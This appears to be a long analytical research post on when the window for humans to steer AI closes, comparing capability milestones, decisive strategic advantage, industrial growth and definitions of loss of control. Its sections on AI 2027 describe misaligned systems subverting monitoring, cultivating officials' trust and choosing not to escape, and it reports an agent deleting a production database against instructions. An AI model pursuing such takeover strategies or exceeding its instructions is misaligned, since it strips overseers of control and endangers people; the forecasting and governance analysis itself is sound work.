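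Tom Davidson's 2023 model measures the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. He has since worked with Houlden on a measure with no final milestone. They ask how much normal AI progress would fit into a short period after AI has automated AI research. In an estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland reported before he published it, Davidson gave a 50% chance that AI would compress three years of normal progress into one.

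This measure has an advantage over the milestones because it doesn't require anyone to define superintelligence or guess how far away it is. Policymakers can also understand it easily, since people have lived through the last three years of progress.

Davidson's estimate doesn't give a window on its own. The window also depends on how many years of normal progress lie between the opening event and the point where action stops working. If that distance is three years, the estimate gives even odds that the window lasts a year or less. If it is ten, the estimate doesn't settle how long the window lasts. The 118 human-only years in AI 2027 can't be used as the distance, because they assume a fixed supply of computing power, while normal progress includes a rapidly growing one.

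According to AI Futures, Davidson and Houlden mostly look at how much less computing power newer software needs to match older AI, and express the gains as extra researchers working in parallel. AI Futures prefers to focus on the quality of research taste, and says its model, unlike Davidson and Houlden's, can account for growth in a company's computing power.

The two groups also disagree about r, the returns to research effort, which has to be above 1 for software progress to accelerate on its own. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast implied a value of about 4, while Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. They differ partly because efficiency gains don't capture new abilities, and new software may allow AI to do things that older software couldn't do with any amount of computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where they say the champion Magnus Carlsen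 could study for billions of years without matching the best programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough. Their objection seems reasonable, though the chess example shows only that such abilities exist, not how much they should add to r.

### Why early dates and short windows go together

In the AI Futures Model, early SC dates tend to go with fast takeoffs. This is visible in b, which is below AI 2027's value in 35% of simulations that reach SC in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. One reason is that some parameters increase the effect of automation on research both before and after SC, so they bring SC forward and also speed up what follows. AI Futures also assumed that if AI gets better at coding quickly, it will probably get better at research taste quickly too, and built in this correlation by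 hand.

Lifland's 30% chance of ASI within a year of AC averages over early and late arrivals of AC. If the model is right, the chance should be higher for an arrival in 2027 and lower for one in 2040. People who get little warning before AC would then also have less time between AC and ASI.

Kokotajlo doubted this partly because companies would have built up a stock of computing power before a late takeoff. He also thought the first methods to reach the threshold would probably use that power very inefficiently, so AI researchers could quickly find large savings and use them to run many more copies. A late AC would then give people more years to prepare before it arrived, but no extra time afterward.

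Both views could be partly right. In the AI Futures Model, growth in computing power slows in the 2030s, so new chips would speed up a late takeoff less, while Kokotajlo is talking about the chips that companies would already own. He didn't expect much evidence in the following year to settle the pace of takeoff, and thought that choosing the right way to model it mattered more at this stage than the parameter values.

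### Where to stop the clock

SAR is the better closing milestone for work that people have to do themselves. Until then, human researchers help choose the experiments and have some understanding of how the systems they build work. In the AI 2027 forecast, AI speeds up research by a factor of 25 at SAR, so a company makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in about two weeks. At that rate, if a safety team needed six months to study a new system, the company would make more than twelve years of ordinary progress in the meantime.

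Human researchers could still contribute something after SAR, because a mixed team might do better than AI alone. But their contribution would shrink quickly as AI's research taste improved, so this would delay the window's close by perhaps a few months.

SAR is too early an end point for people who control the chips. An AI system that does all of a company's research still needs data centres, and managers or governments can switch these off or limit the system's use of them. The AI Futures Model now lets users test policies that cut computing power, which would be pointless if progress after SAR no longer depended on compute. In AI 2027, SAR arrives in August 2027, about two months before the joint committee decides whether to slow down, so a window that closed at SAR would exclude the most important decision in the story.

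Closing the window at ASI, by contrast, may make it look longer than it is. AI that outdoes people at almost everything could probably get around their control of the chips, but AI might be able to do so long before it reaches that level.

The long tail makes an ASI window awkward to use as well. AI 2027's range runs past 2100 partly because the forecast assumes the company gets no new chips, so in some simulations software improvements run out or become extremely slow. Nobody knows where they would run out. Epoch's economic model, GATE, assumes that software can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than today, while Davidson's model sets the limit at a trillion times. The AI Futures Model shortens the tail by adding chips, but Lifland still gives a one-in-five chance of a takeoff longer than about ten years. An average over such a range would mostly reflect guesses about takeoffs that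 last decades.

Anyone who closes the window at ASI should therefore give the odds of particular window lengths instead of a single figure. A median window of two years is little help to a government that needs three years to pass and enforce a law. Lifland's estimate of a 60% chance that ASI arrives within three years of AC is more useful, because it is also the chance that the law comes too late if work on it starts when AC arrives.

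SIAR and TED-AI fall between the two. Their ranges are narrower than ASI's, and they allow for the time in which people still control the chips, but nobody could observe SIAR directly. AI Futures defines it by how far the AI would rank above imagined researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths. TED-AI has a clearer test, since people can count the jobs an AI system can do. It may be the most practical closing milestone of the four for governments, provided they remember that AI could escape their control before reaching it.

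## Closing the window at a decisive strategic advantage

Superhuman researchers and superintelligence are levels of ability, so a company could in principle test for them without looking at anyone else's systems. A decisive strategic advantage also depends on its holder's rivals. Bostrom's definition, which Davidson quotes in the *Takeoff speeds report*, requires "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination".

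If two companies build superintelligence in the same week, neither may have a decisive strategic advantage, however able their systems are. A country with a system well short of superintelligence might have one if nobody else has anything comparable. Advantages outside AI also count. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* frames the usual claim as one about today's superpowers. A superpower would need a smaller lead in AI than a start-up because it already has an army, factories and nuclear weapons.

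### What a lead in time is worth

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a gradual takeoff could also produce a decisive advantage. Many people expect one only if a single project suddenly jumps ahead. They argue that in a gradual takeoff, many projects will advance together and rivals will always be close behind. Kokotajlo assumed, following a slogan of Paul Christiano's, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

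Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. By 1860, for example, a single ironclad steamship could have beaten all the best fleets of 1850 combined. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required should shrink in proportion, from 30 years to between 3 years and about 4 months. Leads of that length are common. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb. Kokotajlo estimated a 30% or greater chance that a gradual takeoff would give a single project or AI the ability to gain a decisive advantage.

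The calculation behind this is

lead in ordinary progress = lead in calendar time × progress multiplier

| Progress multiplier | What a 4-month lead is worth | Lead needed to be 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 30 years |
| 5 | 20 months | 6 years |
| 25 | 100 months | 14 months |
| 250 | 1,000 months (83 years) | 6 weeks |

The table assumes that the multiplier stays constant over the four months. In the AI 2027 forecast, it rises from 5 to 25 in about that time, so a rival four months behind the first superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have just reached the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that getting from the coder to the SAR takes four years of human research, so the lead equals 48 months of that research instead of 100. Kokotajlo overstated the value of a six-month lead when he put it at 15 to 150 years. At 10 to 100 times the ordinary pace, it equals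 5 to 50 years, and the low end is far short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

A bigger problem is that the multipliers in the table apply to AI software, while the 30 years refer to a whole country's technology. A company 100 months ahead in software isn't 100 months ahead in missiles. The historical comparison also overstates the later country's advantage, because a German army sent from 1939 back to 1910 would soon have run out of fuel and spare parts that the economy of 1910 couldn't supply.

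### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused the number of ideas a leader keeps secret with the time a rival needs to catch up. If the leader's secrets are worth three years of ordinary progress and everyone then innovates ten times faster, a rival can match them in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need secrets worth thirty years of ordinary progress.

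He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with the projects if each keeps all its ideas secret. If the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows a little while the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. He told a commenter that the corrected argument came close to the opposite of his original conclusion.

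Multiplying four months by 25 is therefore right only if the leader speeds up first and the rival reaches the same speed four months later. That is roughly what happens in AI 2027, where the acceleration comes from systems the leader keeps for itself. If a company sells the systems that speed up research, its rivals speed up at the same time and its lead shrinks.

So it matters how much of the important research happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo guessed that having 30% of it in a single company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He still believed that the lead required gets shorter as progress speeds up, though he had no data to confirm this. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerates, but he doubted that a company could do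 the same.

### Leaks, copying and rivals with their own AI

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo and Davidson debated how fast rivals would catch up. Kokotajlo pointed out that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If one country advances 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers might still need months or years to copy a product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because once AI does the research, no human employee knows the secrets.

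Davidson agreed about the spies but thought they accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads. Companies reveal a lot through the products they sell and the announcements they make. He believed OpenAI made it much easier for others to build similar systems when it published a graph of how its o1 model improved with more computing power. He also asked why AI would speed up inventing more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues.

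Kokotajlo had been imagining a rival country with only human engineers, while Davidson had in mind one with powerful AI of its own. The hard case is a rival whose AI is six months behind. Using AI 2027 as a guide, Kokotajlo estimated that when the leader's research runs 100 times faster than normal, the rival's AI would still fall short of the best human researchers. Davidson suggested that the leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. He accepted that the rival might then copy too slowly to catch up, but he expected software progress to slow eventually, which would let others get AI that is nearly as good. If building factories still took many years, they could recover.

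According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet it has no durable lead in capability. One reason is that developers have learned to do much more with the same computing power. The lack of a durable lead is good evidence for Davidson's view while companies sell most of their best systems and people do most of the research, but much weaker evidence about a period in which a company hoards its best systems and AI does the research.

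### From capability to power

A lead in AI becomes power only when its holder uses it to gain something such as weapons, factories or control of other people's computers. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state can make a breakthrough and still fall behind if it doesn't build the new technology into its operations. They want the military to secure a supply of drones and use AI in command systems and cyber attacks.

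Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast factories could grow. He uses 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment each one holds. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, because there are too few workers to staff many more factories. If AI could run robots, the economy could manufacture its own workers and reinvest most of its output. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

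Getting to that stage takes longer, because there are few robots today and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects that if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived now, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He leaves out new technology, so the real lag could be shorter, although slow adoption could add a few years.

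He also works out what a head start is worth. If two countries begin with equal industries that grow at the same rate,

ratio of their production = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time of industry | 4-month head start | 1-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times the rival's production | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | About 4,100 times |

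At Binder's pace, a four-month lead gives a country about 26% more factories and weapons than its rival, which is hardly enough to dominate the world. The same lead could bring years' worth of software progress. The disagreement is partly about whether the quality of weapons matters more than the quantity. Kokotajlo's example of ironclads suggests that it does, while *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones.

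A country could also become dominant through economic growth, without a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a scenario in which growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, so the largest economy pulls away from the others. A country would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. But he doubts that the US could keep its technology from other countries, because American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are.

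A single company would have to move much faster. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. To overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else, it would need to double its capital every month. He estimates one doubling a year just after human-level AI, and at that rate it would take nearly nine years. He later decided that he should have started the calculation after the software explosion, when AI would be far more capable, and that a fast enough doubling time was more plausible than he had first thought.

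Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He gave a probability between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI would design and build tiny self-replicating machines in under three months by running experiments in laboratories around the world. Davidson agreed that the probability was above 5%. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for physical industry doubling every week, and whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial race. If that happened, the first country to reach a capability milestone would not gain the decisive advantage.

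### Before superintelligence, years after it, or never

Some routes to power need hardly any factories. One is superhuman hacking, which could come before SAR. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of its hacking ability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of winning through extremely persuasive AI, and lists as an open question how intelligent an AI must be to gain a decisive advantage.

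Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to an early closing date. For decades no nuclear power has been able to disarm another without suffering terrible retaliation, but Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could change this. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find even the quietest submarines with better sensors and sabotage nuclear forces with millions or billions of mouse-sized drones, as he writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*.

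Someone would have to manufacture those drones, and Aschenbrenner himself expects older militaries to be outclassed "within a matter of years". Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that genius or speed can win a war easily, because even the easiest route through prepared defences would take considerable resources. Hacking alone seems more likely to close the window for a country without nuclear weapons, or for citizens whose own government is the target, than for a nuclear power whose submarines can retaliate without outside help.

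These routes give very different windows even under the same forecast of AI's abilities. The table combines AI 2027's median dates with invented lags based on the estimates above.

| Route to a decisive advantage | Closing date | Window from the superhuman coder (March 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, at about the time of SAR | July 2027 | 4 months |
| New kinds of manufacturing, 3 months after superintelligence | July 2028 | 16 months |
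| Robot factories, 4 years after superintelligence | April 2032 | 61 months |

The leader also has to stay ahead until the closing date. A four-month lead would outlast the three months in the second row but not the four years in the third, unless the leader held its rivals back, for example by sabotaging them, buying up most of the chips or getting its government to restrict exports. Rivals that saw they were about to lose could also sabotage the leader or bomb its facilities. A longer lag therefore postpones the closing date and makes it more likely that nobody ever gains the advantage.

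Anyone who ends the window at a decisive strategic advantage should also give the probability that someone gains one. Kokotajlo's estimate of 30% or more is outdated because he gave it before he found his mistake. Davidson argues that a faster takeoff makes a decisive advantage more likely, because AI progress has less time to spread. The probability is therefore higher in scenarios where people already have the least time to intervene.

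The window could also reopen if the holder doesn't use its advantage, because rivals may catch up once its technology stops improving. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the idea of a threshold past which the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. Forethought suggests a country might do this by using a temporary lead to claim the rest of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

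### Whose window closes

If an AI system that doesn't share human goals holds the advantage, the window closes for everyone, including the company that built it. Kokotajlo was more worried about this than about a human group taking over the world. This risk also undermines the case for a country seeking the advantage, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that the AI may take power for itself.

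If people hold the advantage, they can still change how AI turns out. Kokotajlo imagined a project that helped the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised human-level AI instead of taking over the world. But everyone else can act only as far as the holder allows. For example, the holder could ignore a foreign parliament's law against its AI.

The holder's own citizens may also lose their chance to intervene. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers with automated factories and armies could ignore their citizens, as some rulers with oil revenue already do. A state might also hold the advantage in name only. In his review, Kokotajlo describes a company that is taken over by its own AI and then takes over the US government through lobbying and activism boosted by its technology.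 The president would still be in office but could no longer intervene.

The window can also close for one group after another. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. Fifty-one form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology, or a government strong enough to stop groups breaking away, could prevent this. Still, an ally that helps the leading country close everyone else's window might lose its own a few years later.

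### Dating the advantage

The strength of this milestone is that it concerns whether other people can still stop the leader, to which SAR and superintelligence are only rough guides. But nobody can test for it without trying to take over the world, and the date may be unclear even in hindsight. For example, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after World War II. It didn't try to conquer everyone, and it isn't obvious whether it could have.

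Observers could at least set limits on the date the window closes. One reader of Kokotajlo's review proposed half of world output as an upper bound on the advantage required, because whoever controlled that much could probably win by brute force. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills that might let a group take over with less, and find a way to measure each one. For a particular government, the window might plausibly close as early as the day a rival's AI can reliably break into its military networks. A late limit would be the day the rival passes half of world output, which could be years later.

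The size of the lead is easier to track than the advantage itself. A government could record the number of months between the first and second companies reaching a capability, and the share of AI research done inside the leading company. Public releases give only a rough idea of either.

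## Closing the window at loss of control

A decisive strategic advantage closes the window by letting its holder overrule everyone else. But people could also lose the ability to intervene without anyone holding such an advantage and without any dramatic event. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the date worth forecasting is the point of no return, the day when the people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. He thought it might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AI.

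The idea came out of conversations about careers. Suppose someone plans to train for six years and then work on AI safety. If AI takes over in eight years, the plan seems to leave two years of useful work, but if the point of no return comes in five years, it leaves none. Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord making a similar point about climate change, where the damage can arrive long after the last chance to prevent it.

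### Three routes to the point of no return

In Kokotajlo's first example, a company has built a superhuman AI agent but hasn't released it. Nobody knows how to align such a system. Other developers will soon build and deploy their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned AI could oppose the ones they deploy. An AI conquest might take years, but by this point nobody can prevent it.

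The second example involves many weak, narrow AIs rather than a single powerful one. They spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. The AIs make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of powerful positions. People who want to act wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

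The third example requires the least capable AI. In it, AI isn't good at much besides persuasion, but persuasion tools make public debate so factional that AI companies and governments won't take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community of people worried about AI might also fall apart or get worse at finding good plans.

Only the first of these fits easily among the capability milestones, since it requires a superhuman agent. The other two are political changes that could happen before AI can do all of a company's coding. A window that opens at the Automated Coder (AC) and closes at the point of no return could therefore have a negative length.

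### Would the economy give a warning?

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people shouldn't count on the economy speeding up noticeably before the point of no return. Both would result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays. They would arrive together only if the abilities and the delays happened to match.

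He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, while a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction. Companies need years to design products and build factories, while taking power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Regulation could also hold back AI's economic effects until AI is powerful enough to get around it.

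At first, an unaligned AI might only need to keep powerful people ignoring the small group who worry about it, rather than conquer anything. Many respected people would probably already dismiss those worries, so the AI could support the people dismissing them.

Kokotajlo also describes a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to change the economy much but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output then speeds up gradually, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's definition, although the point of no return came at the beginning.

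Kokotajlo points to European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. So many people outside Europe had mostly lost the chance to change the outcome about 150 years before world output began to grow unusually fast. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and it's unclear what in it would correspond to a failure to align AI.

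Kokotajlo later wrote, in a review of his own essay, that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano's reason was that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one arrived. By contrast, Matthew Barnett commented on the essay that steam engines, electricity and computers required costly reorganisation and may have slowed growth at first.

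Davidson's estimates give Christiano some support. Davidson expects AI to be able to perform more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, of cognitive tasks before it can disempower humanity. AI close to that point would therefore have many economic uses, which is partly why he gave only about a 15% chance that it would be adding less than $3 trillion a year by then. But $3 trillion is only about 3% of world output. If that gain were spread over several years, growth might not appear to accelerate, so world growth still seems an unreliable warning sign.

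### Closing before AI can do everything

Davidson's judgement also means that the window could close before 100%-AI. If AI's share of tasks rose steadily over his median of three years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, it would pass 60% after 18 months and 85% after about 29 months. The earliest possible takeover would then come between 7 and 18 months before 100%-AI. The gap might be shorter because AI speeds up research as it does more of the work, or longer if the last few tasks are much harder than the others.

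These percentages are minimums, and disempowering humanity might require AI that can do every task, or even superintelligence. Davidson guesses that superintelligence would arrive within a year of AI that can do all cognitive tasks, unless people choose to go slower. On his numbers, the window from 20%-AI lasts roughly one and a half to four years.

The figures don't limit how early the window could close by Kokotajlo's second and third routes, though. If political opposition has made it impossible to slow AI down, people may already have lost their chance to act when AI can do only 20% of cognitive tasks, even if it won't be able to disempower anyone for years.

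### Influence that fades gradually

Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence might disappear over several years and that the decline might have begun long ago. A commenter on his post objected that he had mentioned this only as an afterthought, and argued that real-world influence was too complicated to have an identifiable point of no return.

The reader's example was a falling ball and a net that can only catch it below a certain speed. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second each second. If the net can catch it at up to 9.8 metres per second, the last chance comes after one second, and if the net can catch it at up to twice that speed, the last chance comes after two. The date of the last chance depends on the net's strength, so it makes no sense to use that date to decide how strong a net to buy.

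Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return isn't an objective fact. He said he defined it relative to a "we", a group or even one person, with some influence that could shrink. The reader also argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the influence is already gone, some of it lost when OpenAI started and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return can't already be past.

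This reply makes the idea usable, but it leaves open how much influence people have to lose. In one place Kokotajlo wrote about losing "most of our ability to reduce AI risk", which suggests that the window closes when influence falls below 50%. In his reply he wrote about the time when the remaining influence "mostly dries up", which sounds more like 10%. If influence halves every h months, then after t months

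share of influence left = 2^(−t/h)

The share falls to 50% after h months and to 10% after about 3.3 × h months. The table compares this with two other invented curves, giving times in months since the window opened.

| How influence declines | Falls to 50% | Falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 12 months | 12 | 40 |
| Hardly changes for a year and a half, then collapses around month 24 | 24 | 28 |
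| Loses 5 points a month for a year, stays at 40% until month 60, then loses 10 points a month | 10 | 63 |

The second curve follows 1/(1 + e^((t − 24)/2)). It gives the longest window with a 50% threshold and the shortest with a 10% threshold, and the third curve does the reverse. So the choice of threshold can change which of two futures seems to give people more time. The choice matters least when influence collapses quickly, as it might if a powerful system seized control, and most when influence declines gradually through politics.

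Measuring from present influence also keeps pushing back the point of no return. If influence halves every year, someone who asks in 2027 will put the 50% point in 2028, and someone who asks in 2028 will put it in 2029. The point is always a year away, even when almost no influence is left. A forecast avoids this only if it fixes the starting date, for example by measuring later influence against influence on 1 January 2027.

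Influence can also grow. One commenter wrote that people can steer a little away from catastrophe today and will be able to do less tomorrow. Another answered that people are steering with little knowledge now and will know more later. A safety team with a dangerous system to study might be able to do more than it could five years earlier, even with less time left. If influence rises before it falls, it may cross the threshold several times, and the window closes at the last crossing.

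### Four events in AI 2027

Instead of choosing a threshold, one could close the window at an event on the way to a takeover. Four plausible events are training that produces a misaligned system, the system's escape from oversight, AI's ability to sustain itself without people, and a physical takeover. *AI 2027* includes all four in its race ending, along with the date it regards as humanity's last chance.

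| Event | Date in the story | Months since the superhuman coder | Months since the public heard about Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain has trained Agent-4, which works against the company | September 2027 | 6 | Already past |
| Last plausible chance for people to control their future | December 2027 | 9 | 2 |
| AI has completely subverted the monitoring system | Mid-2028 | About 15 | About 8 |
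| AI can sustain itself without people | No date, but by mid-2030 | Up to 39 | Up to 32 |
| AI kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | About 39 | About 32 |

The public seems to have more than two and a half years if the window closes at the killing, but two months on the writers' own view.

Agent-4's training doesn't close the window, because the committee of company and government representatives could still have stopped using the system in October, when it voted 6 to 4 to continue. The worried members of the safety team had no way to act after that vote, so their window closed two months before the committee's. Kokotajlo's "we" allows for this sort of difference.

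By December, Agent-4 has built a successor, Agent-5, which works for Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to win trust. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders consult it every day. Within months, they no longer want to shut it down, even though they still can, because they would find losing it as disabling as losing both a laptop and a best friend.

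The system never escapes from its data centre. Lifland told AXRP that copying itself onto outside computers would usually be a bad strategy for a misaligned AI, although many people expect it to do so. The leading companies control most of the AI chips, so an escaped system would fall behind the systems that stayed, and people would unite against it if they noticed. By staying, it can gain influence over the company and then the government.

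Lifland allowed that a misaligned AI might still flee if it couldn't pass its goals on to its successor, since it might then have nothing to lose, or if rival companies had aligned AI that could expose it. But a government that waits for an AI to escape could miss the point of no return, because a system that powerful people trust has little reason to leave.

### Why the takeover waits until 2030

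In AI 2027, AI kills humans about two and a half years after superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return comes in late 2027, and that AI has little reason to hurry after that. The main risk in waiting is that people might take back control, which AI knows is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks the few more galaxies that the expanding universe puts out of reach every year are too small a loss to matter, though some people argue that they would make AI rush.

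Waiting gives AI time to build an industrial base that doesn't need people. During 2028 and 2029, AI directs the construction of robots, which build more factories. By the end of 2028, they are producing a million new robots a month. Lifland admitted that the writers hadn't thought very hard about the exact timing. The interval is therefore much weaker evidence than the earlier dates, which are based on a forecast of software progress.

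Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. He said several of his co-authors had put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. If AI took power and left people alive, there might be no obvious event to mark the takeover.

### AI that could survive without people

At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra defined the industrial milestone on her blog Planned Obsolescence as a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a group of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by about the start of 2036.

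This test is demanding because AI would have to repair power stations and buildings, mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers and etch chips. It could run more copies on existing hardware for a while by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would need new hardware. Over longer periods, it would have to find new materials and energy sources and protect itself from threats such as solar storms.

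The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the AI population might not survive without people. Cotra considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on both, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the industry by more than a couple of years.

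Self-sufficiency is a useful limit on how early a competent AI would kill everyone, since doing so before it could sustain itself would destroy the AI too. But Cotra points out that AI might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. Self-sufficiency is therefore probably too late to mark the close of the window, and in AI 2027 it could be more than two years too late.

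AI self-sufficiency might be more useful as something to watch for. Cotra suggests that if a present-day system tried to take over, it would probably try to become more self-sufficient, and people could look for signs of this. The date when AI became self-sufficient would still be unclear, because she expects a period in which AI does most of the research, there are many robots, and nobody is sure whether the few people still working could be replaced.

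### Official definitions

Laws and expert reports also use the term "loss of control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, compared their definitions and found no agreement. The main definitions come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's US bill, a RAND report on emergency preparedness, the *International AI Safety Report* by a large international group of experts, and the 2025 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research.

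| Source | What loss of control means | Would it cover an AI agent that deletes a company's database against instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, if read literally |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI breaks its operators' rules, exceeds its intended scope or resists shutdown, among other things | Yes, if read literally |
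| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results | Probably not |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 and Singapore Consensus 2025 | AI operates outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |

The database case happened in 2025, when an AI coding agent wiped a company's production database after people had told it not to change anything. On a literal reading of the first two definitions, the window closed that year at the latest, before AI had reached AC. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 would also count as a loss of control, because they went beyond their intended scope. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU Code is meant to be read so broadly, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the European market.

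The two definitions in the last row of the table are closer to the point of no return because they depend on whether people can recover control. But they don't specify how to establish that there's no clear path to doing so, or who has to be unable to see one. A company's engineers might see a path that the government doesn't know about.

According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition describes loss of control as AI operating beyond anyone's control, with control expensive or impossible to regain. Because this includes cases where control is expensive to regain, it covers losses of control that people could later reverse. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that AI would need abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans.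 Computer Weekly reports that the safety report concluded AI can't yet cause such a scenario, and that there isn't enough evidence to determine when or how it might.

None of these definitions includes a date or a test that would establish one. The experts seem aware of this gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists assessing the risk of loss of control as a research priority, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) covers indications and warning.

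### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to make the term more precise by looking at what researchers have in mind when they write about losing control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They used the estimates to separate three degrees:

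- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The damage stays below about $1.4 billion, the figure for a national-level event in a US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great harm, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity dies out. The other four scenarios belong here.

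Stix and colleagues meant to measure both severity (how badly AI harms people) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Persistence matters more for the window, because people can still intervene if they can stop the harm. But their taxonomy uses the same economic estimate for both, so it can't distinguish a very costly event that people end within a week from an equally costly one that nobody can end.

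Neither of the two more serious degrees, bounded and strict loss of control, makes a good closing milestone. In one bounded scenario, AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline, so the window narrows badly and then reopens. Strict loss of control is permanent, but by then it's far too late to act. Stix and colleagues also left out gradual human disempowerment because it's so uncertain, although it's the most natural description of Kokotajlo's second route.

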